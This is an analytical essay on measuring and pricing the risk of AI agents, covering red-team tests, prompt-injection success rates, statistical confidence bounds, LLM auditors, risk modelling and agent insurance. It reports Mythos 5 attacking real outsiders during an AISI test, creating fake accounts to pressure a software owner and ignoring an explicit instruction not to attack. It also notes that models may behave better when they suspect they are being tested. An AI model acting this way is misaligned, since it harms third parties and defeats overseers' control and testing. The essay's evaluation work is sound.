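A tester turns a taxonomy into a test suite by writing scenarios for each category and a pass rule for each scenario. The tester then runs the scenarios and counts the failures. Under tool misuse, a scenario for the refund agent might be a customer message with a hidden instruction to refund an order that arrived safely. The agent passes if the payment records show no refund for that order when the conversation ends. If it issues the refund in 6 of 300 runs, its failure rate is 2 per cent.

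Researchers have built such tests for several years. ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to imitate an agent's tools, so nobody had to connect a risky agent to real ones. AgentHarm (2024) measured whether agents would carry out plainly malicious requests. AgentDojo (2024) hid an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo uses a program to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, so whether an agent passes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

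### A restaurant agent and a stock adviser

In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) start with a taxonomy and end with a single score. They tested two systems, an agent that takes restaurant bookings and a team of three agents that gives stock advice and places simulated trades. The tests were "black-box", meaning that the researchers used only the systems' public interfaces and never looked at the code. They ran each system with four small or older models, including GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

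A program creates the scenarios by varying, combining and complicating seed prompts, such as a request for personal data. A privacy scenario might start with a harmless question about contact details and end with a request for every customer's email address. Each of the seven domains has 120 scenarios, so each agent faces 840 with each model.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then judges every conversation against five to seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent disclosed personal data without permission. A conversation's score is the share of criteria the agent violated, and a domain's score is the average over its scenarios. People review conversations that score above 0.6, and if they confirm the result, the score rises by 10 per cent. Under the printed formula, a confirmed conversation in which the agent violated every criterion scores 1.1 on a scale that should stop at 1. A conversation that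 the reviewers reject as a false alarm keeps its original score.

| Domain | Example of a failure | Restaurant agent | Stock agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Books every table, then cancels them all | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| Output quality | Invents figures for a stock that doesn't exist | 26.25 | 42.5 |
| Tool misuse | Runs a customer's database command | 15 | 28.75 |
| Privacy | Lists customers' phone numbers | 37.5 | 65 |
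| Reliability and observability | Accepts "notanumber" as a phone number | 21.25 | 33.75 |
| Agent behaviour | Deletes two days of bookings on request | 31.25 | 46.25 |
| Access control | Agrees to run code that copies a system file | 18.75 | 11.25 |
| Average | | 29.5 | 40.5 |

(Scores are out of 100 and averaged over the four models. Higher is worse.)

Kumar and colleagues' results don't really support their conclusion that an agent's architecture matters more than its model. The two agents' averages differ by 11 points, but the stock agent's total varies by 14 points depending on the model, from 35.7 to 50. The two agents also do different jobs with different tools, so the gap between them could have several causes.

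The judge had to rely heavily on what the agents wrote. In the example about deleted bookings, the agent replied that it had cleared the database, and the judge counted this as a destructive act. Checking the database would have shown whether the bookings were gone. In another example, the judge marked the stock agent down for revealing a transaction, although the reply described the user's own purchase. The researchers compared the judge's scores with their own assessments of 200 responses per system. They report strong agreement on high scores and weaker agreement on borderline cases, but give no figures.

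All 56 domain scores are multiples of 5, which would be unlikely if each were an unrounded average over 120 conversations. The paper doesn't explain why. The researchers may have rounded the scores, or they may have based each one on only 20 pass-or-fail conversations.

The researchers also filtered the scenarios, which affects what the scores mean. They tried each one on a cautious baseline agent and replaced it as too weak if it drew no worrying response. Suppose a tester wrote 1,000 attacks on the refund agent and kept only the 120 that had worked on another agent. If the refund agent failed 60 of those and none of the rest, its failure rate would be 50 per cent on the final test and 6 per cent on the original set.

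A filter like this can discard useful tests, for a reason Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If unsafe agents fail a scenario 90 per cent of the time and safe ones 10 per cent, a single pass divides the odds that an agent is unsafe by nine. If safe agents fail it 85 per cent of the time, a pass lowers those odds by only a third. The most informative scenarios are those that careful agents pass and careless ones fail, and some of these would have looked "too weak" to Kumar and colleagues.

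### Where do the weights come from?

The overall score is a weighted sum:

R = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₇*r*₇

Here *r* is a domain's score and *w* is its weight. The paper doesn't give the weights, but its printed totals match the averages of the seven scores, so the weights were presumably equal. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement, because it means an invented fact about a stock counts as much in the total as a leak of customer data.

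The choice of weights can change which agent looks safer. With equal weights, the stock agent scores 36.4 on Mistral Small and 35.7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If governance counted double, the scores would be 38.1 and 40, and the Gemini version would look riskier.

Missing results also affect the score. The stock agent crashed during the access control tests when it ran on the model Kimi K2, and the researchers recorded the crash as a 0, the best possible score. Leaving out access control would raise the agent's total from 40 to 46.7.

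### A failure rate is not yet a risk

A failure rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Both agents score 56.25 on governance, but one might block a restaurant's tables for an evening, while the other, if used outside a simulation, might buy unwanted shares.

A test result also leaves out exposure and the frequency of attacks. Suppose the refund agent follows 2 per cent of prompt injections and handles 10,000 conversations a month. If one conversation in 1,000 contains an attack, the company can expect one wrongful refund every five months. If one in ten does, it can expect 20 a month. The agent and its test result are the same in both cases, so the company cannot find out which case it is in by testing the agent. Estimating the expected loss would also require data on costs.

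Ordinary mistakes are easier to estimate because they don't depend on an attacker. If the agent misreads 2 per cent of normal requests in tests, and those requests resemble real ones, the company can expect about 200 misread requests a month.

### Current models on current tests

Fixed attacks of the kind AgentDojo introduced rarely work on recent models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested them on seven models in October and found that they succeeded between 0 and 2.2 per cent of the time. But when the attacker wanted a wrong outcome close to the user's own task, the success rate rose to between 3.4 and 16.4 per cent. Such an attack might make the refund agent refund the wrong one of a customer's two orders, rather than send money to a stranger.

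The type of attack also changes how the models compare. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 look equally safe on fixed attacks, at 0.8 and 0.7 per cent, but they score 13.7 and 3.4 per cent on the closer targets. Giving the attacker three attempts instead of one raised the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.7 to 32.4 per cent.

In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. By the fall, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), fewer than 1 per cent of attacks carried over from a public arena succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In the same paper, teams of AI agents searched for new attacks, and the findings suggest that even very capable models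 may remain vulnerable.

A defence can also pass a fixed test and still fail against an attacker who adapts. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent.

The share of runs in which an agent is counted as compromised depends on the scoring method, even when the attacks are the same. *INFUSE* (2026) reports 19.6 per cent with a language model as the judge and 15.4 per cent with a rule-based check.

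### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 test conversations without a failure. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper limit, which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 conversations at that rate |
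|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

So a perfect result on 300 runs is compatible with up to 100 failures in 10,000 refund conversations. The real number may well be much lower, but the test can't show that.

When a test allows no failures, passing depends partly on chance. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes robot skills that had to complete 100 trials without a safety stop. A skill that needs a stop in 1 per cent of trials would pass this test 37 per cent of the time. Of two versions of a skill for placing a phone on a stand, one had no stops and passed, while the other had one stop and failed. That difference is almost no evidence that one version was safer than the other.

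The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Three hundred rewordings of one attack provide much less evidence than 300 different attacks. Published results often make these assumptions hard to check. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares selected safety results from AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. A reader can't calculate a bound if a developer reports 0 per cent without the number of trials.

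A company learns very little about rare harms from clean test runs. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate half as high. After 520 clean prompts, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by only 23 per cent. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts wouldn't halve those odds. But Kaur also argues against dismissing such tests. If the two rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the same 520 clean prompts cut the odds in favour of the higher rate by a factor of about 14, which is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be.

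### When a test differs from the job

A July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how hard it is to apply a test result to ordinary use. AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the owner. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

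Such behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), but customers would not see it at that rate. The testers had asked the agents to break into a system, given them internet access and switched off safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection to find out why it happened. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, all suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of this information, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions, so a test that only questioned the model would have missed the problem. When the notes also included an explicit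 instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. These rates could be too high, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main replay results. The rates could also be too low, because a model may behave better than usual if it suspects its conduct is being tested, and the newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect this.

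Opus 5.5 had 300 runs, so the simple bound on its attack rate would be 1 per cent. But these were 100 scenarios repeated three times, and the model may have recognised the test, so the bound isn't safe to use. GPT-5.5 had 500 runs without an attack, but its stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of its task. It might attack more often where attacking is easier.

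One remedy is to build tests from real use. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI has it respond to past conversations and counts undesirable behaviour in its replies. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of behaviour in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that where the real rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of about 10.

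This is good evidence that tests can predict how often a model misbehaves. The company with the refund agent could do something similar with old customer messages. But those messages contain only the attacks that people have already tried, and a company with a few thousand messages couldn't measure a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

### Language models as auditors

Some questions about an agent concern documents more than behaviour, such as whether a company has a working approval process. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has automated such reviews in a tool called AI Risk Intelligence (AIRI). In *Can your governance keep pace with your AI ambitions?* (2026), AWS presents it as a way to turn frameworks such as NIST's and OWASP's into continuous checks.

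For each control, AIRI extracts the criteria from the framework, finds evidence in the system's design documents, settings and company policies, and decides whether the control works. It repeats each judgement several times and uses semantic entropy to measure how much the conclusions vary. This measure usually groups answers by meaning and calculates how evenly they are spread across the groups. With ten runs, the entropy is 0 if all reach the same conclusion, about 0.47 bits if they split nine to one, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two conclusions. When the conclusions vary a lot, AIRI sends the question to a person. AWS doesn't give the number of repeats or the cut-off.

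In AWS's example, an assistant with access to email, a calendar and customer records is rated Medium overall, with a pass rate just above 50 per cent across hundreds of controls. It has eight Critical findings and seven High ones. Under TrustX's rule, a single top rating would have put the agent in the highest tier. AWS doesn't explain how its tool reaches Medium despite eight Critical findings, so the aggregation rule is again a judgement that outsiders can't check.

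Repeating a judgement reduces random errors. If a judge were right 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes were independent, the majority of five runs would be right 94 per cent of the time. But when one model reads the same documents five times, its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the refund agent's documents and settings gave a $200 limit that its code didn't enforce, all five runs would probably rate the limit as working. The entropy would then be 0, so the tool wouldn't ask a person.

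A model can also make the same mistake repeatedly because of how it reasons. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the target of the attack was a real person, they found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the person was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was a machine, although many human programmers keep such files. Repeating the question would have produced more answers with the same flaw. Mythos 5 was judging the target of its own attack, and the researchers suspect that its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, so an auditor with no stake in the answer might do better.

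Measuring the tool's accuracy requires cases with known answers. A company could remove ten controls from a copy of its system, leave the documents unchanged, and count how many of the missing controls the tool finds. AWS says people validate the results before a team sees them, but it reports no error rate for the tool or the reviewers.

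## Can agent risk be stated as a probability and a loss?

A company can turn a failure rate into an expected loss by also estimating how often attacks arrive and how much each successful one costs. In a made-up example, the refund agent handles 10,000 conversations a month, 0.5 per cent of them are hostile, and 4 per cent of the hostile ones succeed. The agent therefore faces 50 attacks a month and pays two wrongful refunds on average. At $200 each, the expected loss is $400 a month.

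The company can add the $400 to the expected losses of its other agents, or compare it with the wages of someone who would check refunds. It couldn't do either with the agent's AIVSS score of 7.4. It can also check the $400 against its accounts, which it couldn't do with the score. If wrongful refunds cost $3,000 a month for half a year, at least one of the inputs to the estimate was almost certainly too low.

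### One very bad month

Now suppose an attacker finds a message that works every time and sends it from many accounts. The agent pays 1,000 refunds before anyone notices, which costs $200,000. If this has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any month, it adds $4,000 to the expected monthly loss.

| Event | Expected number a month | Cost of each | Expected monthly loss | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
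| Single wrongful refund | 2 | $200 | $400 | Logs and tests |
| Repeated attack | 0.02 | $200,000 | $4,000 | A guess |
| Total | | | $4,400 | |

The rare event makes up 91 per cent of the total, and its estimate is the weakest. A monthly chance of 0.5 per cent would add $1,000 to the total, and a chance of 5 per cent would add $10,000. Waiting for evidence doesn't help much, because even at 5 per cent, an agent would go its first year without such an attack more than half the time.

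The $4,400 average also doesn't match any actual month. The company would lose about $400 in most months and have roughly a one in five chance of a $200,000 loss at some point in a year. A firm that couldn't survive that loss should pay more attention to its probability than to the average.

Even so, the company can use a rough dollar figure to estimate what a control is worth. Suppose it caps total refunds at $2,000 a day and staff would notice a repeated attack within three days. The attack would then cost at most $6,000, or $120 a month on average, so the cap would save $3,880 a month. The company can compare that saving with the cost of delaying refunds to honest customers on busy days.

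### Estimating what nobody has counted

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the paths from an initial fault to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe each is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that the method needs changes because AI systems adapt to new contexts, are hard to inspect, and can harm society in ways that go beyond a technical failure. The paper's estimates use bands that span orders of magnitude, so an assessor chooses between something like one in a hundred and one in a thousand, rather than between 2 and 3 per cent.

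*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, sets out a more detailed procedure. An analyst picks a scenario, splits it into steps, and estimates the yearly loss without AI. Experts then estimate how each number in that estimate would change if an AI could pass certain tests, and a simulation combines their answers. The aim is to produce a result that a regulator could compare with a limit, as in aviation. US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

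SaferAI's main application concerns criminals who use AI to attack companies. The losses therefore come from the misuse of a model, not from a deployed agent that goes wrong, but the method could work for either. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack. In one, skilled gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. These are the estimates for a world without useful AI:

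| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, including victims who don't pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

An attack succeeds only if every step does. Nine of the steps are uncertain, each with a 50 to 90 per cent chance of success. Multiplying those chances gives the attack a 6.4 per cent chance of success. The yearly loss is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

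Readers can check where each input comes from. The researchers' estimate of ten gangs, for example, starts with about 700 individuals and groups that use ransomware supplied by others. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 40 per cent of those gangs target companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those get in through a software flaw. Their sources disagree about the share that both steal and encrypt data, and they chose 40 per cent because it was the most directly usable figure. If the true share were 80 per cent, the estimated yearly loss would double.

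Small errors can also compound. If each of the nine steps were a tenth more likely than the researchers estimate, the chance of success would be 15 per cent instead of 6.4 per cent.

### Asking experts about AI

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts how many gangs there would be, or how likely a given step would be to succeed, if an AI could solve a particular task. They approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine took part. Each gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

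This takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario alone has ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert must make 50 estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore used human experts for that scenario only, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for all nine scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

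To combine the answers, a program picks an expert, draws a value for each input from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. Drawing all the inputs from one expert matters because someone who is pessimistic about one input may be pessimistic about the rest, and mixing experts would hide this.

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely yearly loss | 95th percentile |
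|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every task used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

(These results come from the simulated experts.)

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The $1 million difference between the $103 million figure and the $102 million baseline doesn't measure how much AI adds, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

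In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time raised the expected loss. The expected loss fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which excluded the highest losses and lowered the average. These decreases probably reflect how the simulated experts made their estimates more than any change in crime. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they suspect that experts who give a range around an average don't properly account for rare catastrophes.

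The same approach could improve the 2 per cent guess for the refund agent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each month that someone finds a message that works repeatedly, and a 10 per cent chance that the company's monitoring then misses the attack until 1,000 refunds have gone out. Multiplying these gives 2 per cent. The 20 per cent is still a guess, but the company can check the 10 per cent by testing its monitoring with fake attacks on a copy of the system.

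### Pricing each task

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies probabilities and losses to deployed agents. It uses a record of an agent's actions to estimate a loss for each task the agent does for a particular customer. The customer matters because the same deletion might cost nothing in a test environment but a great deal in a bank. A program rates each action for how hard it is to reverse, how far the damage could spread, and three other properties. The other ratings are multiplied by the irreversibility rating, so an action that only reads data scores zero whatever its other ratings.

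The score is then converted into a chance of a claim, and the customer's assets and the policy's terms determine the payout. The premium is:

Premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected claim + *λ* × average claim in the worst 5 per cent of cases

Here *θ* is a mark-up on the expected claim, and *λ* sets the charge for rare, large claims. Suppose a policy for the refund agent covers losses above $50,000, up to a maximum payout of $100,000. A repeated attack would trigger the full $100,000, so the expected claim is $2,000 a month. In the worst 5 per cent of months, two in five would include such an attack, so the average claim would be $40,000. With a *θ* of 0.2 and a *λ* of 0.03, the premium is $2,400 + $1,200 = $3,600 a month. If the company introduced the daily cap, the attack would cost only $6,000 and the policy would never pay out for it, so the company would do better to introduce the cap than to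 buy the policy.

Xu and colleagues also distinguish between moving a loss to someone else and preventing it. Their rule is to intervene when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of intervening. If a human check costs $3 and always catches a wrongful refund, it is worth making on a $195 refund when the chance of fraud is above about 1.5 per cent, and on a $15 refund when the chance is above 20 per cent.

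In a simulated set of customers, this method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, compared with charging everyone who used the same product the same price. But the researchers' own rules set both the losses and the prices, so the test mainly shows that detailed records would help if those rules were right. The risk score performed much less well on 5,000 records of coding agents. Given one bad run and one good one, it would rank them correctly about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers also warn that a high score may mean danger in coding, but a customer service agent may fail because it does too little.

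### When many agents fail together

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with its own refund agent, and pays the full $200,000 for every repeated attack. It should expect to pay an average of $40 million a month. If the attacks are independent, about 200 will happen each month, and the total will usually be within a few million dollars of that average. But if all the agents run on the same model and one message works on every one of them, the insurer pays nothing in 98 per cent of months and $2 billion in the others. The average is still $40 million, and adding customers doesn't reduce the danger.

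This is a realistic worry because three companies supply the models for over 80 per cent of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. The report advises insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in those models for now. It adds that this exclusion is hard to apply without detailed logs, because an adjuster has to work out whether the model or the customer's set-up was to blame. The refund agent's logs are only partial, so the company and its insurer could easily end up in a dispute.

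### What insurers and AIUC-1 ask for

Trout, the report's lead author, works for AIUC, the insurance start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard, and so has a stake in the market the report describes. The report's list of questions for applicants is still useful. An insurer should ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, who manages its risks, and what logs and test results exist. The report also suggests checking whether the person in charge knows the "rule of two". Under this rule, which the refund agent breaks, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes.

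AIUC-1 goes further than most standards because it requires agents to reach set results in standardised tests, which are repeated every quarter. ISO/IEC 42001 requires reliability tests and NIST's framework recommends them, but neither sets a pass mark. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the other half of the process, BSI's audit of the company's policies and controls. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get an insurance policy backed by the standard, and that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

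A certificate alone isn't enough to set a price. Two certified agents can have different failure rates, and one that trades shares can lose far more than one that summarises documents. The premium that Trout and colleagues propose therefore multiplies several estimates. Tests under normal conditions estimate the chance of failure, deliberate attacks help show how bad a failure could be, and the customer's actual use of AI determines the exposure. Further factors adjust for the system's safeguards, its sector and the risk of many simultaneous claims.

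This is advice to insurers rather than a record of what they charge, but there are precedents in other fields. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent after engineering inspections. In the United States, an industry body scores each community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5, and property insurers charge lower premiums for better scores. The report suggests something similar for agents. Insurers can translate such a score into dollars, but they need claims data to work out how much a point is worth.

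### Few claims to learn from

Xu and colleagues state that there are no histories of settled claims for AI agents yet. Public databases of AI incidents rarely give exact costs, according to Trout and colleagues, so insurers will probably have to rely on their own records.

Their report estimates that from 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year, while an index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 per cent over the two years. The report warns that the data is noisy and combines very different kinds of incident. The largest losses also seem to be growing, from a small refund dispute with Air Canada in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit by a solar company, which says false claims in Google's AI search cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If incidents per unit of use fell by 80 per cent but became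 ten times as costly, the expected loss per unit of use would double.

Many insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. Since January 2026, standard wording has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Other policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this omission could lead to disputed claims. Cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes how agents complicate that question. For example, a customer who persuades the refund agent to make a payment may not have broken into any system.

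Specialist policies are starting to fill the gap, some with limits of up to $50 million. In November, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reported on one for smaller companies. These policies show that some insurers are willing to set a price, but they don't show that the price is accurate, because an insurer can protect itself from a bad estimate with a low limit, many exclusions or a high premium.

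### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The obvious objection is that a manager may treat a figure such as $4,400 a month as a measurement and forget that most of it comes from a guess. Multiplying more inputs can make this worse, because a long calculation looks rigorous even if every input is doubtful. SaferAI's range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion is so wide that a critic could fairly question how much the modelling added.

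Murray and colleagues reply that words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong than numbers. If a model predicts that AI will increase yearly losses tenfold, but they hardly change, people can find the mistake. Experts who disagree about a total can also trace their disagreement to a particular input. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurance pricing was remarkably accurate by the 1970s. This suggests that risk can be estimated even from sparse data, although reactors change far more slowly than agents.

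The reply is strongest for common events. The company would be slow to correct its estimate for the repeated attack. Suppose it thinks the monthly chance of an attack is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 5 per cent. After a year without an attack, it should lower the probability of the 5 per cent figure only from 50 to 41 per cent, and its expected monthly loss from $7,000 to about $6,450. By then the agent may be running on a different model.

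How much this matters depends on the decision. The daily cap saves an average of $970 a month if the chance of a repeated attack is 0.5 per cent and $9,700 if it is 5 per cent. If the cap costs $200 a month in delays and complaints, the company should introduce it either way. The insurance policy is harder to judge. At a premium of $3,600 a month, the expected claim is $500 at the lower chance and $5,000 at the higher one, so the insurer could be charging about seven times the expected claim or losing an average of $1,400 a month on each policy.

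## Do the scores agree with one another and with what happens?

The company can't check a score of 7.4 or a High rating against its accounts, so it needs other checks. Assessors who score the same agent should get similar results, different scoring systems should rank the same agents in roughly the same order, and higher scores should predict more harm. A score can do well on one of these checks and badly on the others. For example, assessors would all agree on a score that counted the letters in an agent's name, but that score wouldn't help predict harm.

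### How far do assessors agree?

AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, so any disagreement about CVSS carries over. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each under version 3.1. Users split about 60 to 40 on whether a flaw could harm systems beyond the vulnerable one, for all five flaws the researchers examined on this question. Finn's coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for ratings that look random, was below 0.1 for each flaw.

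Participants also disagreed about whether an attack needs another person to take part, which was a problem in OWASP's goal manipulation example too. In one flaw, an attacker leaves a script on a web page and it runs when somebody visits. Only 58 per cent of participants counted the visit as taking part, although the official guidance does. About 30 per cent had never read the CVSS documentation. Participants who used the documentation were more accurate, but years of experience with CVSS made no difference.

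Nine months later, 59 participants rated two of the same flaws again. Sixty-eight per cent of them moved at least one flaw to a different severity band, and 51 of the 118 ratings changed band. These figures probably overstate the inconsistency in everyday scoring, because the researchers picked flaws and metrics that experienced users had called troublesome. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that Oracle, which publishes many CVSS scores, was consistent, so an organisation with enough practice may score much more consistently than these participants did.

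For agents, agreement between raters varies widely. In the study by Aviv and colleagues, the AIVSS raters practised on examples first and then agreed on the band 92 per cent of the time. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts with no shared examples to calibrate against audited 75 skills for medical research agents and gave the same rank to only 28. Liu and colleagues report no agreement study for TrustX.

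Some disagreements are about evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating to 60 per cent of the controls and differed by more than one level on only one. Most disagreements were about controls that were described in a document but not enforced by anything the assessors could inspect.

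*AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of agents, tested this more directly. When a new panel of judges used the same evidence file, it gave the same overall level as the original panel in all eight cases. When both the panel and the evidence file were new, the levels matched in only 11 of 22 cases. Eight cases are too few to show that panels always agree, since a true agreement rate of 70 per cent would produce eight matches out of eight about 6 per cent of the time.

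In the 22 cases with new evidence, the panels gave identical ratings to 84 per cent of the items that both had rated, but small differences added up, and they agreed on the overall level only half the time. In more than half of the item differences, one panel rated an item that the other left unassessed. A company that wants consistent scores should therefore probably standardise the evidence before it rewrites the rubric.

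### The refund agent's results side by side

| Method | What it scores | How it reaches a result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | One prompt injection flaw | Raises the CVSS score towards 10 | 7.4 out of 10, High |
| CISA's decision tree | The same flaw | Looks up an action | "Track" |
| TrustX | The whole agent | Takes the highest rating | High, or Medium on milder readings |
| Finance score | The whole agent | Averages four ratings | 1.75 out of 3, below the 2.5 threshold |
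| *Recursive Governance* | The whole agent | Combines impact, autonomy and tools | 18.8 out of 38, Tier 2 of 3 |

The two High results don't confirm each other, because one is for a flaw and the other is for the whole agent. AIVSS and CISA's tree assess the same flaw but disagree, mainly because they use different inputs; only AIVSS counts the agent's own traits.

TrustX and the finance score give the agent different results only because they combine ratings differently. On the stricter reading, with a 3 for action authority, the agent's twelve TrustX ratings average 1.75, the same as its finance score. TrustX rates the agent High because of that single 3. The finance score also includes a 3, for autonomy, so its four ratings would make the agent High under TrustX's rule.

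Testing whether two systems rank agents alike requires more than one agent. Liu and colleagues' ratings of seven typical agents allow a rough test, because they cover three of the four dimensions in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*. They don't cover the fourth, policy mutability, so its score could be anything from 1 to 3. The table assumes that the dimensions have equal weight and that a 3 for reversibility means "hardest to reverse".

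| Type of agent | TrustX tier | Possible finance score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical agent | High | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Autonomous agent | High | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Tool-using agent | High | 1.75 to 2.25 |
| Decision support | High | 1.25 to 1.75 |
| Transaction agent | Medium | 1.25 to 1.75 |
| Knowledge assistant | Medium | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Code autocomplete | Medium | 1.0 to 1.5 |

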